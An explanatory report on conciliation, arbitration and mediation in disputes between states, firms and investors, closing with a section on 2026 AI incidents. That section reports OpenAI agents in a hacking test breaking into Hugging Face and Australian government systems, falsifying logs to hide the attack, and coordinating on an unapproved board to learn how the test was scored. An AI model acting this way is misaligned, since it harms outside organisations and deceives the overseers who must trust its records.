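| Belize and Guatemala, 2000–03 | No war | Guatemala refused | – | No, before the International Court of Justice since 2019 |
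| Timor-Leste and Australia, 2016–18 | None | Yes, except on the pipeline | Yes | The boundary dispute is, apart from its provisional parts |
| Qatar against Saudi Arabia and against the Emirates, 2018–21 (two cases) | None | The commissions proposed nothing | – | Yes, through diplomacy |
| Palestine and Israel, 2018–24 | War in Gaza from 2023 | Israel refused | No | No |

Governments accepted terms in three of the eight cases. Some classify the division of the East African Community's assets as conciliation, which would make it a fourth success. The eight cases are not a random sample, and even if they were, three successes would be consistent with a true acceptance rate between about 9 and 76 per cent. The first column is also weak evidence, because in most of these cases nobody expected the procedure to prevent a war.

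Only Iceland and Norway achieved everything. Robin Churchill, a law of the sea scholar cited by the NUS Centre for International Law, warned against generalising from their case because the two countries had always been on very good terms and were unlikely to find oil worth producing. Leiden Law Blog adds that refusing the recommendation would have damaged their relationship. This gave both governments a reason to comply that most parties to a serious dispute don't have.

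### Larger datasets on territorial claims

Conciliations are rare, so most statistical evidence comes from related procedures. The main source is the Issue Correlates of War project (ICOW), a dataset of claims that states have made to each other's land, rivers and sea areas. Its land claims cover the Americas and Western Europe from 1816 to 2001. Its maritime and river claims begin in 1900, and the river claims also cover the Middle East. The Timor Sea case is therefore outside both the regions and the years the dataset covers.

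Prawer (2017), in *Does Arbitration Solve Conflicts?*, counts 1,687 attempts at peaceful settlement in these data. Governments negotiated directly in 1,155 of them, used a third party without binding powers in 462, and went to arbitration or a court in 70. The non-binding group combines good offices, fact-finding and mediation. Researchers usually analyse it as a whole, so the results do not separate out conciliation.

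Bakaki and Mehrl examine 869 attempts that each followed an earlier one in the same dispute. Their five categories closely match acceptance, compliance and a lasting end to the dispute.

| Result of the attempt | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 393 | 45 per cent |
| Agreement that at least one side did not ratify | 81 | 9 per cent |
| Ratified agreement that at least one side broke | 34 | 4 per cent |
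| Agreement kept, but the claim continued | 252 | 29 per cent |
| Agreement kept and the claim ended | 109 | 13 per cent |

They describe the 869 attempts as third-party, but Prawer finds only 532 third-party attempts in what appears to be the same version of the data, so the 869 probably include some direct negotiations.

Lack of enforcement does not appear to be the main reason attempts fail. Governments reached 476 agreements and kept 361 of them, or 76 per cent. Binding awards are too few to explain this rate. Even if all 70 were in the sample and governments had honoured every one, they would still have kept 291 of the other 406 agreements, or 72 per cent. Parties much more often reached no agreement, or kept one that left the claim open, than broke an agreement.

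Prawer cautions that the ICOW coders counted any agreement, however small, even one that only postponed the talks. A promise to meet later is easy to keep, so some of the compliance may mean very little.

The success rate also depends on whether attempts or disputes are counted. Between 1897 and 1928, third parties made eight attempts to settle a dispute between Chile and Peru left over from an earlier war. Five produced no agreement, two produced agreements that both sides kept, and the last ended the claim. The success rate is therefore one in eight by attempt but one in one by dispute. A single failed conciliation is weak evidence about whether a dispute can be settled.

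### Binding and non-binding procedures compared

Several studies of the ICOW data find that binding procedures do better than non-binding ones. Mitchell and Hensel (2007), in *International institutions and compliance with agreements*, found that states were more likely to comply with an agreement if an international institution, rather than another third party, had helped to manage the dispute. The advantage was greatest when the institution's decision was binding. Shared membership of organisations that promote peace also improved compliance, even if those organisations took no part in the dispute.

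In *The Effectiveness of International Arbitration and Adjudication*, Gent and Shannon (2010) asked whether territorial claims ended. Prawer quotes their conclusion that arbitration and adjudication end territorial disputes more effectively than direct negotiations or non-binding help from a third party. Gent and Shannon attribute this partly to the legal character of the decision.

The newer study by Bakaki and Mehrl gives the size of the difference. They used an ordered probit model, a form of regression for outcomes that can be ranked from worst to best, and controlled for the importance of the claim, its age, the number of previous attempts and the two states' military strength. Compared with a non-binding attempt, a binding one was:

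- 52 percentage points less likely to end without agreement
- 28 points more likely to end in an agreement that both sides kept but that left the claim open
- 21 points more likely to end the claim

The first figure exaggerates arbitration's advantage because ICOW counts an arbitral award as an agreement, even if the loser dislikes the result. Arbitration therefore succeeds by this measure almost whenever the arbitrators finish their work. The third figure is the fairest comparison, since a claim has to end in the same way under either procedure.

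Governments have also usually obeyed the International Court of Justice and its predecessor. *Compliance with ICJ/PCIJ Decisions on Territorial, River, and Maritime Issues*, a study of 29 cases completed by May 2007, found that both parties accepted the ruling in 28 of them, including three in which one party first went back to the court.

Bakaki and Mehrl mainly studied whether changing methods helps. They estimate that it does, though less than using a binding procedure. Once the parties to a dispute had tried both kinds of procedure, an attempt to settle it was 11 percentage points less likely to end without agreement and 5 points more likely to end the claim. They found no statistically significant difference between moving from non-binding to binding methods and the reverse. These results fit the Beagle case, where mediation succeeded after an award had failed, and suggest that a failed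 conciliation may help prepare the parties for a different procedure.

### Mediation in international crises

A second group of studies uses data from the International Crisis Behavior project, which records crises where governments saw a high risk of war. These crises are closer to an incident, because the first aim is to keep them from getting worse.

*Mediation Style and Crisis Outcomes* (Kyle Beardsley and colleagues, 2006) compares three styles of mediation in crises between 1918 and 2001. Facilitators pass on information and arrange meetings, formulators propose terms, and manipulators also offer rewards or threaten punishments. Manipulation did most to produce formal agreements and end crises, while facilitation did most to reduce tension between the states over the following years.

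In *Agreement without Peace?* (2008), Beardsley followed states after their crises had ended. Mediation made a new crisis less likely at first but more likely later, especially when the mediator had used leverage. He argued that outside pressure can make a settlement attractive while the pressure lasts, but that the terms may no longer suit both sides once the mediator loses interest. Mediation can also cut short what each side learns about its opponent's strength and determination.

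Conciliators normally work as facilitators and formulators and have no means of threatening the parties. If these results apply to conciliation, it should produce fewer agreements than mediation by a great power, but more lasting ones. The 1929 Chaco settlement does not test this because it left out the main dispute.

### How the selection effect distorts these results

Governments do not choose procedures at random, so a procedure's high success rate may show only that governments use it for easier disputes. Suppose there are 100 disputes, half of them easy and half hard. Whatever the procedure, four in five easy disputes end and one in five hard ones do. Governments send 20 disputes to arbitration, 15 of them easy, and the rest to conciliation. Then 13 of the 20 arbitrated disputes end, or 65 per cent, compared with 37 of the 80 conciliated ones, or 46 per cent. Arbitration looks 19 points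 better, although the choice of procedure made no difference to any dispute. That gap is nearly as large as the 21 points that Bakaki and Mehrl estimate.

There is good reason to think that governments mostly keep cases they could not bear to lose away from the world court, which would make its record of 28 out of 29 less surprising. In *Decision Control and the Pursuit of Binding Conflict Management*, Gent and Shannon (2011) point out that states rarely choose binding procedures despite the evidence that they work so well. A government that goes to court gives up control over the outcome, and it will do this more readily if it could live with losing. In *Bargaining power and the arbitration and adjudication of territorial claims*, Gent and Shannon (2014) concluded that states pursue and obey rulings only when they expect the ruling to reflect the balance of power.

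The type of claim also affects which procedure states choose. Owsiak and Mitchell (2019), in *Conflict Management in Land, River, and Maritime Claims*, found that states tend to use direct talks and arbitration for land, non-binding third parties for rivers, and multilateral negotiations and legal processes for the sea. A simple comparison of binding and non-binding procedures is therefore partly a comparison of different kinds of dispute. Bakaki and Mehrl control for the type of claim.

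Selection can also make binding procedures look less successful than they are. Governments often turn to a court after everything else has failed, and the court then receives the hardest disputes. Of the 80 attempts that Bakaki and Mehrl classify as following a change of method, 66 came in disputes where the first change was from non-binding to binding. On balance, selection probably still makes arbitration look more successful than it is, because both governments usually have to agree to it, so either can keep a case out.

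Bakaki and Mehrl try to correct for selection by first estimating which claims attract third parties. They find weak evidence that these claims are somewhat more likely to end well for reasons their other variables do not capture. But the correction does not account for why governments chose one third-party procedure over another, so selection could still bias the main comparison.

The crisis studies are probably biased in the opposite direction. Outsiders are most likely to step in when a crisis is dangerous or keeps recurring. Such disputes would relapse more often even without a mediator, so Beardsley's long-run result may make mediation look worse than it is. The same applies to manipulation if great powers use threats and rewards mainly in the crises that worry them most.

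The success rate of voluntary conciliation probably overstates how well it works, since both governments must want it enough to set up a commission. Compulsory conciliation is a somewhat better test because the respondent has not chosen it, although the applicant still decides which disputes to bring. Of the four compulsory cases that have finished or stopped, only the Timor Sea conciliation produced a settlement. This is a poor rate, but three of the four arose from one treaty on racial discrimination, and two of those became unnecessary when the governments settled elsewhere.

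In the mediation data, states often reach agreements without a binding decision and keep most of them, but many of these agreements do not end the underlying claim. This is limited evidence about conciliation, because almost none of the cases had a formal investigation or a written report, so the data cannot show what either adds.

### What unequal power does to the bargaining range

Averages over many disputes also hide differences between them, one of the largest being the balance of power. In the bargaining model, if A would win with probability 0.9 and fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, A expects 0.8 from fighting and B expects nothing. Both prefer a settlement to conflict only if A gets between 0.8 and 1. An even split fails, even if it looks fair, because A would get 0.3 less than it expects from fighting.

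This is the basis of the argument that conciliation confirms the existing balance of power. A commission that wants both governments to accept its terms has to propose something the stronger one prefers to conflict, and here that leaves B at most a fifth of the stake. The commission's impartiality may even hurt B, because it is harder to complain later about terms that a neutral body recommended. The stronger side can also usually wait longer and pay for more lawyers.

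The argument for conciliation starts from the same numbers. B's share can be anything from nothing to 0.2, and in direct talks A would push it towards nothing. A commission that proposes 0.2 offers B everything the two sides save by avoiding conflict. If the proposal rests on a reasoned standard, such as a legal rule or an expert finding, A may find it hard to dismiss as a favour to B.

Public criticism for refusing would also lower the minimum A will accept, but it would have to hurt A by another 0.3 to make an even split acceptable, and publicity alone will seldom do that much harm. Access to a court could do more. If B could take A to a court where each had an even chance of winning and litigation cost each side 0.1, the range of settlements both would accept would run from 0.4 to 0.6. A weak government should therefore care a great deal about what happens if conciliation fails.

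Gent and Shannon similarly argued in 2011 that rulings based on law can give weak states outcomes they could not get by negotiating. This suggests that a weak state should prefer a court to a conciliation commission. But their 2014 result indicates that a strong state that expects the law to override its power will try to avoid court, and may disobey the ruling if it loses, so the weak state must often choose between conciliation and no third-party process at all.

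In Bakaki and Mehrl's model, attempts go worse when the challenger is stronger relative to its target (the challenger is the state that wants to change the existing position). Scaling from their other estimates, a challenger a hundred times as strong as its target would be roughly 15 percentage points more likely to end an attempt without agreement than one of equal strength. They describe the strength ratio as logged, but its values run up to 4,673, so they seem to have used the raw figures. For a weaker challenger, the ratio lies between 0 and 1, so the model's predictions are almost the same as for equal strength. The result therefore concerns strong states that make demands on weak ones, and has almost no bearing on a case like Timor-Leste's.

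### Timor-Leste and Australia

Australia and Timor-Leste, the parties to the Timor Sea conciliation, were very unequal. The Timor Sea Conciliation Commission put Australia's land area at about 500 times Timor-Leste's. Australia also had a diplomatic service and a navy that Timor-Leste could not match, and its budget did not depend on Timor Sea gas.

Timor-Leste did better through conciliation than in its earlier negotiations. Its share of revenue from Greater Sunrise rose from half under the 2006 treaty to 70 or 80 per cent, and it got the permanent boundary it had wanted since independence. The commissioners record that Timor-Leste saw such a boundary as part of completing its sovereignty, so it valued the boundary apart from the money. The right to start the procedure without Australia's agreement mattered most, since Australia preferred not to discuss a permanent boundary at all.

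Australia's greater power still affected the terms. It kept the Corallina and Laminaria fields until they ran out, and the treaty gave Timor-Leste no compensation for revenue that Australia had already collected. Nobody can say whether a court would have given Timor-Leste more, because no court could hear the case. The comparison with 2006 may also overstate the commission's effect, because Timor-Leste had already decided to end that year's treaty and Australia would have had to negotiate again anyway.

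Timor-Leste also had more leverage than its size suggests. The companies could not safely invest billions of dollars in Greater Sunrise while the two governments disputed the seabed, so Timor-Leste could in effect block the project. The allegation that Australian agents had bugged its cabinet offices during the earlier negotiations embarrassed the Australian government. In February 2016 the Australian Labor Party, then in opposition, promised to negotiate a boundary and accept a binding decision if the talks failed, so ministers could not count on support at home for refusing.

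Timor-Leste also benefited from timing. In July 2016 an arbitral tribunal under the law of the sea convention ruled against China's claims in the South China Sea, and Australia urged China to respect the ruling. The Timor Sea commission opened its public proceedings the following month. Australia would have looked foolish if it had walked out of a procedure under the same convention it was telling China to obey. No one can measure how much this mattered, but it made refusal more damaging for Australia, as the model requires, and conciliation gave Timor-Leste a public forum in which to use that pressure. A weak state should not expect the same result against an opponent that cares less about its legal reputation.

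### The Letelier and Moffitt commission

In the dispute between the United States and Chile, the stronger state made the claim. In 1976, a car bomb in Washington killed Orlando Letelier, an opponent of General Augusto Pinochet's military government, and his American colleague Ronni Moffitt. American investigators traced the bombing to Chile's secret police.

The families sued Chile in an American court. Chile did not defend the case, and in 1980 the judge awarded them nearly $5 million, about $2 million of it as punishment. They could not collect, and in 1984 an appeals court refused to let them seize the Chilean state airline's property. The United States later invoked its 1914 Bryan treaty with Chile, but Pinochet's government denied responsibility.

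An elected government took office in Chile in March 1990, and that June the two countries agreed on a way to use the treaty. Chile would make a payment without admitting liability. A commission of five would decide only the amount, which was to equal what Chile would have owed had it been liable. Both governments agreed in advance to honour the figure. In January 1992 the commission set it at about $2.6 million, and Chile paid.

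Because of the advance promise, this was not conciliation in the strict sense. The NUS Centre for International Law lists it as an inquiry, and it worked like an arbitration in setting the amount. In 1980, by contrast, Iceland and Norway had promised only to "pay reasonable regard" to their commission's recommendations. Chile's compliance is therefore weak evidence that states accept proposals they are free to refuse. It shows that a government may agree to be bound on the narrow question of how much to pay if the commission does not decide the harder question of who was to blame.

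The case supports both sides of the argument about unequal power. The United States got the payment it wanted, and the commission never asked whether Chile should pay at all. But the commission applied a legal standard that limited the sum to compensation, and it awarded a little over half of what the American judge had ordered. Most of the reduction came from leaving out punitive damages, so Chile saved little on ordinary compensation. Chile probably valued the wording more, because it let the new government pay the families without conceding that an American court had authority over Chile.

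The United States had considerable leverage over Chile, and it had little to do with the commission. Congress had banned arms sales to Chile in 1976, and a 1981 law made lifting the ban depend partly on Chile's cooperation in bringing the accused to justice. President George H. W. Bush lifted the ban in late 1990, a few months after the agreement. Chile also wanted the trade preferences that the United States had suspended over labour rights, and regained them in early 1991.

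That leverage had existed for years without persuading Pinochet to pay for a crime by his own secret police. His successors were not responsible for the crime and had their own reasons to break with the dictatorship. In 1993 a Chilean court convicted Manuel Contreras, the former head of the secret police, and his deputy of ordering the murder. The change of government probably explains the settlement better than either the pressure or the procedure, although the 1914 treaty gave both countries a ready-made and fairly dignified way to carry it out.

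## Conciliation and fact-finding in disputes involving firms

A judgment is usually easier to collect from an ordinary firm than from a state, because a court can usually seize a firm's money or stock. The families of Orlando Letelier and Ronni Moffitt, for example, won a judgment against Chile but could not collect it. In a dispute involving firms, either side can sue if talks fail, so each compares a settlement offer with the ruling it expects, allowing for legal costs. A signed settlement is normally a contract, and either side can sue if the other breaks it. This largely removes the problem of promises that will not last, unless a firm goes bankrupt. Escalation usually means a lawsuit or the end of a business relationship.

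The option of going to court also makes conciliation harder in some ways. A firm that admits a mistake to a conciliator may give its opponent evidence, so it relies heavily on the without-prejudice rule. The time limit for suing may also run out during the talks. Chang (2022), in *Promoting Investor-State Conciliation and Mediation*, therefore suggests that investment treaties suspend such limits during conciliation.

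Aron Broches, the first head of the World Bank's arbitration centre, thought a court or tribunal suited disputes in which the relationship was already over. If the two sides wanted to keep working together, he recommended conciliation, at least as a first step. *Conciliation and Mediation in Investor-State Dispute Settlement Provisions* (Weeramantry, Chang and Sherard-Chow, 2021) quotes him expressing surprise in 1983 at how seldom investment contracts provided for it.

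### Construction dispute boards

The owner of a half-built tunnel and the contractor digging it depend heavily on each other. When the rock is wetter or harder than the drawings indicated, work has to continue while they decide who pays. Colorado's highway department used an early dispute review board in 1975, on the second bore of the Eisenhower Tunnel. The World Bank later required boards on the large projects it financed.

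The two sides in a construction project set up a dispute board when work begins, before any dispute arises. American railway emergency boards, by contrast, start only after bargaining has failed. On a construction board, each side typically proposes one member, whom the other must approve, and those two choose a chair. Most members are engineers. They receive progress reports and visit the site every few months, whether or not there is a dispute, so they don't have to reconstruct conditions they have already seen, such as wet rock, from photographs years later.

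If the managers on site cannot agree, either side can refer the question to the board. Both sides file short statements and explain their case at a hearing, often through the engineers who did the work. The board recommends an answer within a few weeks and gives its reasons. Each side then has a fixed period to reject the recommendation and can still go to arbitration or court. Under the International Chamber of Commerce's rules, a recommendation becomes binding if neither side objects within 30 days. This is useful because a manager who would hesitate to sign a concession can accept one by doing nothing.

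Many American contracts let a court or arbitrator see the recommendation later, contrary to the usual without-prejudice rule. This makes a reasonable recommendation riskier to reject, but it also gives both sides a reason to treat the hearing as a rehearsal for a trial.

Some dispute boards go beyond conciliation and make binding decisions. Under the standard contracts of FIDIC, the international federation of consulting engineers, the parties must obey a board's decision at once, even if an arbitrator may later overturn it. This does not guarantee quick payment. In November 2008 such a board ordered Indonesia's state gas company, PGN, to pay a pipeline contractor about $17.3 million. PGN disputed the decision and did not pay. Singapore's Court of Appeal did not uphold an arbitral award enforcing the decision until May 2015.

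The best-known success rate comes from the Dispute Resolution Board Foundation, an association that promotes dispute boards and whose members include many people who serve on them. It has said that up to 98 per cent of disputes end at the board, without arbitration or a lawsuit. The foundation relies largely on what its members report. It also counts a dispute as ended whether the parties accepted the recommendation, negotiated other terms or dropped the claim.

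The larger problem is that most building disputes settle before trial even without a board. If nine in ten would have done so, the board accounts for only 8 of the 98 percentage points, though it would still have cut lawsuits by four-fifths, from ten in every hundred disputes to two. Owners who agree to pay for a standing board are probably also easier to deal with than those who refuse. The boards very likely help, but the 98 per cent figure does not measure how much.

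### Conciliation at ICSID

Disputes between foreign investors and governments seem to suit conciliation too, since a mine or power station may operate for decades. In 1958 the World Bank's president, Eugene Black, drew up a plan that settled a dispute between the City of Tokyo and French bondholders. That year his colleague William Iliff mediated between Egypt and the shareholders of the Suez Canal Company, and Black helped complete the settlement. As Weeramantry and colleagues recount, these cases gave Broches the idea for the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), which governments created by treaty in 1965. Its drafters expected conciliation to be the preferred method, according to *Amicable Investor-State Dispute Settlement at ICSID* (Nitschke, 2019).

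An ICSID conciliation starts with a request to the Secretary-General, and both sides must have consented in writing, either in advance or for the particular dispute. They appoint a commission of one conciliator or an uneven number of conciliators. The commission clarifies the issues, hears both sides and can recommend terms at any stage. If the parties agree, its report records the agreement. If it sees no prospect of agreement, it closes the case and records only that the parties failed to agree. The law of the sea procedure, by contrast, ends in conclusions on fact and law. An investor or government at ICSID therefore risks less by speaking openly or by refusing reasonable terms.

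Investors have overwhelmingly chosen arbitration. The counts below run to the end of 2025 and come from ICSID's half-yearly statistics (2026) and its special issue on contract cases (2026).

| | Conciliation | Arbitration |
|---|---|---|
| Cases registered | 15 | 1,070 |
| Of these, cases relying on a contract | 13 | 162 |
| Concluded cases that probably ended in agreement | Three or four out of twelve | About 21 per cent |

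The last row is partly reconstructed because ICSID publishes only percentages for conciliation. Commissions produced reports in 83 per cent of concluded cases, and 80 per cent of those reports recorded failure. These figures fit twelve cases, with eight reports of failure, two reports of agreement and two cases discontinued. *Underutilization of ADR in ISDS* (Ubilava 2022) lists three cases that the parties settled, so at least one of the discontinued cases must have been settled. The 21 per cent for arbitration covers cases that both sides asked to end and those in which the tribunal recorded a settlement as an award. Arbitration has therefore probably produced well over a hundred settlements, far more than conciliation.

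A dispute between Trinidad and Tobago and the American oil company Tesoro led to the first completed conciliation in which the parties negotiated an agreement on the conciliator's advice. The conciliation began in 1983 under a contract that provided for conciliation first and arbitration afterwards. The conciliator, the British judge Lord Wilberforce, saw his task as assessing each side's arguments and their chances of success before a tribunal. The parties settled in November 1985.

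The formal outcome of a conciliation can reveal little about its effect, as the dispute over Papua New Guinea's Porgera gold mine shows. The government refused to renew the mining lease in 2020, and the company, Barrick (Niugini), started conciliation. The commission issued its report on 9 April 2021. On the same day, the company and the government signed a framework agreement, which they had negotiated directly, to reopen the mine. It is hard to say how much the conciliation contributed.

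### Why investors rarely use it

A lack of treaty clauses partly explains this. Weeramantry and colleagues searched 3,815 investment agreements and found that 2,674 (70 per cent) don't provide for conciliation or mediation between an investor and a state, though some of these do provide for it between the two governments. The search probably missed some clauses, because the two databases they used don't include every treaty and some texts are incomplete. They also included treaties that had ended or never come into force.

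But the same search found 806 treaties in which governments had consented to conciliation in advance. Investors had hardly used that consent. By 2022 Ubilava could find only one ICSID conciliation based on a treaty, a claim against Albania. Adding more such clauses would therefore probably make little difference.

Treaty wording may have put investors off conciliation. In 703 treaties the government consents to "conciliation or arbitration". An investor's lawyer may read "or" to mean that a client who tries conciliation loses the right to arbitrate if it fails. Chang argues convincingly that this reading is wrong. The drafters of the ICSID convention meant to allow one after the other, and early Dutch and British records on such clauses show no intention to make investors choose. Still, a lawyer with a large claim has little reason to take the risk when the client can go straight to arbitration.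 Chang also thinks that most conciliations arise under contracts partly because some contracts require conciliation first. Only seven of the treaties that Weeramantry and colleagues examined require conciliation or mediation before arbitration.

Conciliation can fail to start even when both parties are willing. In 2012, after its Supreme Court had ruled for Vodafone, India changed its tax law so that it could tax the company's earlier purchase of an Indian telephone business. Both sides explored conciliation, but Vodafone wanted to use United Nations rules and India wanted to use its own conciliation law. Chang regards this disagreement as a main reason the attempt failed. Vodafone went to arbitration in 2014 and won in 2020, and a year later India offered to settle its disputes over retrospective taxes. A default set of rules in the treaty would have removed the disagreement over rules,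 though perhaps not India's reluctance to give up the tax.

### ICSID's 2022 rules

In 2022 ICSID made its conciliation rules more flexible and introduced separate rules for mediation. A mediation can involve any state and any investor in a dispute about an investment, even if the investor is a national of that state. Both sides must agree to take part, and they can mediate before or during an arbitration. Mediating during an arbitration is useful because the tribunal's early rulings may change what each side expects to win.

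Under ICSID's new fact-finding rules, a government and a company that disagree about, say, pollution from a mine can ask a committee to investigate before either brings a claim. The committee reports which facts it has established and explains why it could not establish others. According to ICSID's *Termination of the Proceeding*, the committee makes a recommendation only if the parties have asked for one. The case lapses if the parties take no step to appoint the committee within 120 days or another period they have agreed on.

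There is little evidence of how often parties use ICSID's fact-finding or mediation procedures. According to Mondaq's *New ICSID Rules Take Effect*, nobody had ever invoked the earlier fact-finding rules, which dated from 1978. ICSID's *Confidentiality and Use of Information* explains that, under the new rules, even the fact that two parties have sought fact-finding is confidential unless they agree otherwise. ICSID's totals of registered cases cover only arbitration and conciliation. In ICSID's *Message from Martina* (2026), Secretary-General Martina Polasek says her staff now tell the parties about mediation at the start of every arbitration, but she does not say how many have tried it.

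In the year to June 2026, 37 per cent of concluded ICSID arbitrations ended in settlement or discontinuance, up from 21 per cent the year before, according to HSF Kramer's *ICSID Caseload Statistics 2026* (2026). Mediation may have contributed, but so few cases concluded that the rate could have risen by chance, and the rate over ICSID's whole history is 34 per cent.

### Complaints to National Contact Points

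Workers and villagers who believe a multinational company has harmed them usually have no contract with it and no treaty to invoke. Some can complain to a National Contact Point. Each of the roughly fifty governments that follow the Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) must maintain one. The guidelines cover matters such as labour conditions, human rights and the environment, but companies have no legal duty to follow them.

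The contact point first decides whether the complaint deserves further examination. This decision should take about three months. If the complaint goes forward, the contact point offers mediation or conciliation. If the parties reach an agreement, it publishes a statement on the result. If they do not, or if the company refuses to take part, it still publishes a statement, usually with recommendations. Some contact points also say whether the company broke the guidelines. A company can therefore refuse to negotiate without stopping the procedure, much as a government can in compulsory conciliation.

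The OECD reported that about half the complaints its members' contact points had accepted between 2011 and 2015 ended in agreement. OECD Watch, a network of campaign groups, looked at 250 complaints from communities and other groups between 2000 and 2015. It concluded that only 1 per cent had directly improved conditions for the victims and 14 per cent had led to some beneficial result. Both findings can be right, because the OECD left out complaints that contact points had turned away, and a company can agree to revise its policy without paying anybody. For a worker who has lost a job, OECD Watch's measure is more relevant, although the network has an interest in showing that the procedure is too weak.

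The Dutch contact point had a clear success with the brewer Heineken. In 2015 former workers of its Congolese subsidiary, Bralima, complained on behalf of 168 people that the company had wrongly dismissed between 1999 and 2003, when rebels controlled the city of Bukavu. The contact point brought the two sides together in Uganda and France, and they reached an agreement in August 2017. The settlement amount was confidential, though newspapers put it at more than €1 million. Heineken also promised a policy on doing business in conflict zones. The claims were well over a decade old, so the workers would probably have struggled to win as much in court.

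China Gold International Resources, a mining company based in Vancouver, refused to take part in conciliation. In 2014 a Canadian group complained about the company's mine in Tibet, where a landslide had killed 83 workers the year before. The company did not respond to the Canadian contact point's offers of help. In April 2015 the contact point published its statement, and Canada withdrew the support its trade diplomats gave the company abroad, but the company still did not take part. Its largest shareholder belonged to the Chinese state, so it could probably manage without Canadian diplomats. The same penalty might have worked better on a firm bidding for foreign government contracts.

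### Enforcing a settlement abroad

A mediated settlement signed in one country may be hard to enforce in another. Traditionally, if a government or company broke the settlement, the other side had to sue for breach of contract, often in the defaulter's own courts. The Singapore Convention on Mediation, a United Nations treaty meant to deal with this, was finished in 2018 and came into force in September 2020.

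Under the convention, a party takes the signed agreement to a court in a member country, with evidence that it resulted from mediation, for which a mediator's signature is enough. The court must enforce the agreement under its own procedures, without retrying the original dispute. It can refuse on limited grounds, for example if the agreement is invalid, if the mediator's serious misconduct led a party to sign, or if enforcement would violate the country's public policy. The convention defines "mediation" broadly enough to include conciliation. It applies only to agreements that the parties have signed, so they can still refuse a proposal.

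By May 2025, 57 countries had signed the convention but only 18 had become parties, according to Bizcommunity's *Energy disputes see a shift*. The convention covers commercial settlements. Ubilava notes that it does not define "commercial", but thinks the term probably includes disputes between investors and states. A country can exempt agreements that its own government signs, so an investor should check for such an exemption before relying on the convention.

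Ubilava doubts that weak enforcement was ever the main reason investors avoided conciliation, and the arbitration figures support her. Parties who settle during an ICSID arbitration can ask the tribunal to turn their agreement into an award, which is much easier to enforce than a contract. Yet of the cases that ended in settlement or at both sides' request, fewer than one in five ended with such an award. Some defendants had no doubt already paid, but if fear of default were the main obstacle, one would expect more parties to ask for an award.

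### Why officials and managers avoid settling

The person who decides whether to settle a dispute rarely bears the cost of continuing it. Wolters Kluwer's *The Current Landscape of ISDS Mediation* describes officials who fear being asked later, "who authorized this payment?" They may also need approval from the finance, justice and foreign ministries, any of which can refuse. If a tribunal orders the government to pay, no official has to defend the decision to pay.

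Suppose an investor claims $100 million and has an even chance of winning all of it, and arbitration would cost each side $10 million. If they arbitrate, the government expects to lose $60 million and the investor expects to gain $40 million, so both would do better to settle for any amount between those figures. Now suppose the official responsible gets full blame for legal fees and settlement payments, but only half the blame for money a tribunal awards. To the official, arbitration feels like a loss of $35 million ($10 million in fees plus half of the expected $50 million award). The official will therefore agree to pay no more than $35 million, which the investor will refuse, and the case will go to arbitration even though both the government and the investor would have preferred a deal.

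Managers may also have reasons to prefer a ruling to a settlement. A company may treat legal fees as a routine expense but charge a settlement to the division that made the mistake. The manager who approved the project may want a ruling that it was sound, and may hope to have changed jobs before the ruling comes. Investors often see a government's offer to mediate as an attempt to gain time, and they are sometimes right. Arbitration at ICSID already takes 47 months on average, and adding a year of talks would delay any payment by the government further.

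Some reluctance to settle protects the public. A secret settlement can hide a bribe or a favour to a well-connected company, and a finance ministry should ask why the government is paying. The two sides can address part of this concern by publishing the terms while keeping the negotiations confidential. Governments can also name in advance one body with authority to settle, so that it is clear who authorised a payment.

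### The case for early neutral evaluation

An outside opinion on the likely result can make a concession easier to defend. In early neutral evaluation, which the federal court in San Francisco began using in 1985, an experienced lawyer hears a short version of both cases before the parties have spent much on them. The evaluator writes down who would probably win, and roughly how much. In San Francisco the parties can settle before they hear the evaluation. Wilberforce did something similar in the Tesoro case.

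If the evaluator valued the $100 million claim at about $50 million, the official could show colleagues that a payment of $45 million was reasonable. Suppose this reduced the blame for settling by a quarter. The official would then agree to pay up to about $47 million, so there would again be terms that both sides could accept, even though neither side's chance of winning had changed.

Conciliation can also correct overconfidence. Randall Kiser and colleagues compared the last settlement offers with the eventual results in 2,054 civil cases, mainly in California. About 61 per cent of the plaintiffs who refused an offer did no better at trial, at an average cost of some $43,000. Defendants made the equivalent mistake in about 24 per cent of cases, but at an average cost of $1.1 million. Investors have similar reasons for caution. Tribunals have awarded no damages in 54 per cent of the ICSID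 arbitrations they decided, and half the amount claimed or less in about two-thirds of the rest.

The direct evidence is less encouraging. In 1996 the RAND Corporation, a research institute, evaluated mediation and neutral evaluation programmes in six US federal courts and found no strong statistical evidence that they saved time or money. An early evaluator may not have seen the decisive documents, and the side that gets a favourable opinion may demand better terms. An evaluation also does little for a government that wants a precedent or for an investor whose business the government has already seized.

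Conciliation of an investment dispute costs little compared with the arbitration that may follow. Chang cites an average of $182,000 for an ICSID conciliation, excluding the parties' lawyers, and an evaluation by one person should cost less. It is harder to get a party to ask for conciliation, because asking can look like weakness. In a 2020 survey by Queen Mary University of London, cited by Ubilava, 63 per cent of investors favoured making mediation compulsory before arbitration. Many scholars object that compulsory mediation does not suit every dispute. Requiring the parties to attend only one short evaluation would meet most of that objection, and officials would not have to justify attending.

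## AI incidents between firms and states in 2026

Builders, investors and mining companies usually know who their opponent is and often have a contract or treaty to rely on. An organisation harmed by another company's AI system may have no contract or treaty, and may not know at first whose system was responsible.

Several such incidents became public in 2026. They involved agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps with little supervision. Agents run by OpenAI broke into the systems of the firm Hugging Face and, separately, of the Australian government. None of these incidents is known to have gone to conciliation, although two firms could use the procedure without disclosing it. The United States and China also agreed in 2026 to warn each other about serious AI incidents.

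### OpenAI and Hugging Face

Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data, disclosed on 16 July 2026 that its systems had been attacked from 11 to 13 July. On 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried out the attack, according to the company's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and coverage in Fortune. The agents had been taking a test of how well they could attack computer systems. VOA, an American public broadcaster, cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 of them took part and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs.

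The attack was public for four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. Anyone reading the news during that time would naturally have suspected human hackers.

OpenAI investigated the attack, and so did two outside organisations: METR, which measures what AI models can do, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. All three published their reports on 26 August, 44 days after the attack ended. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) describes about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated but exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI had not approved. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, rather than steal the answers.

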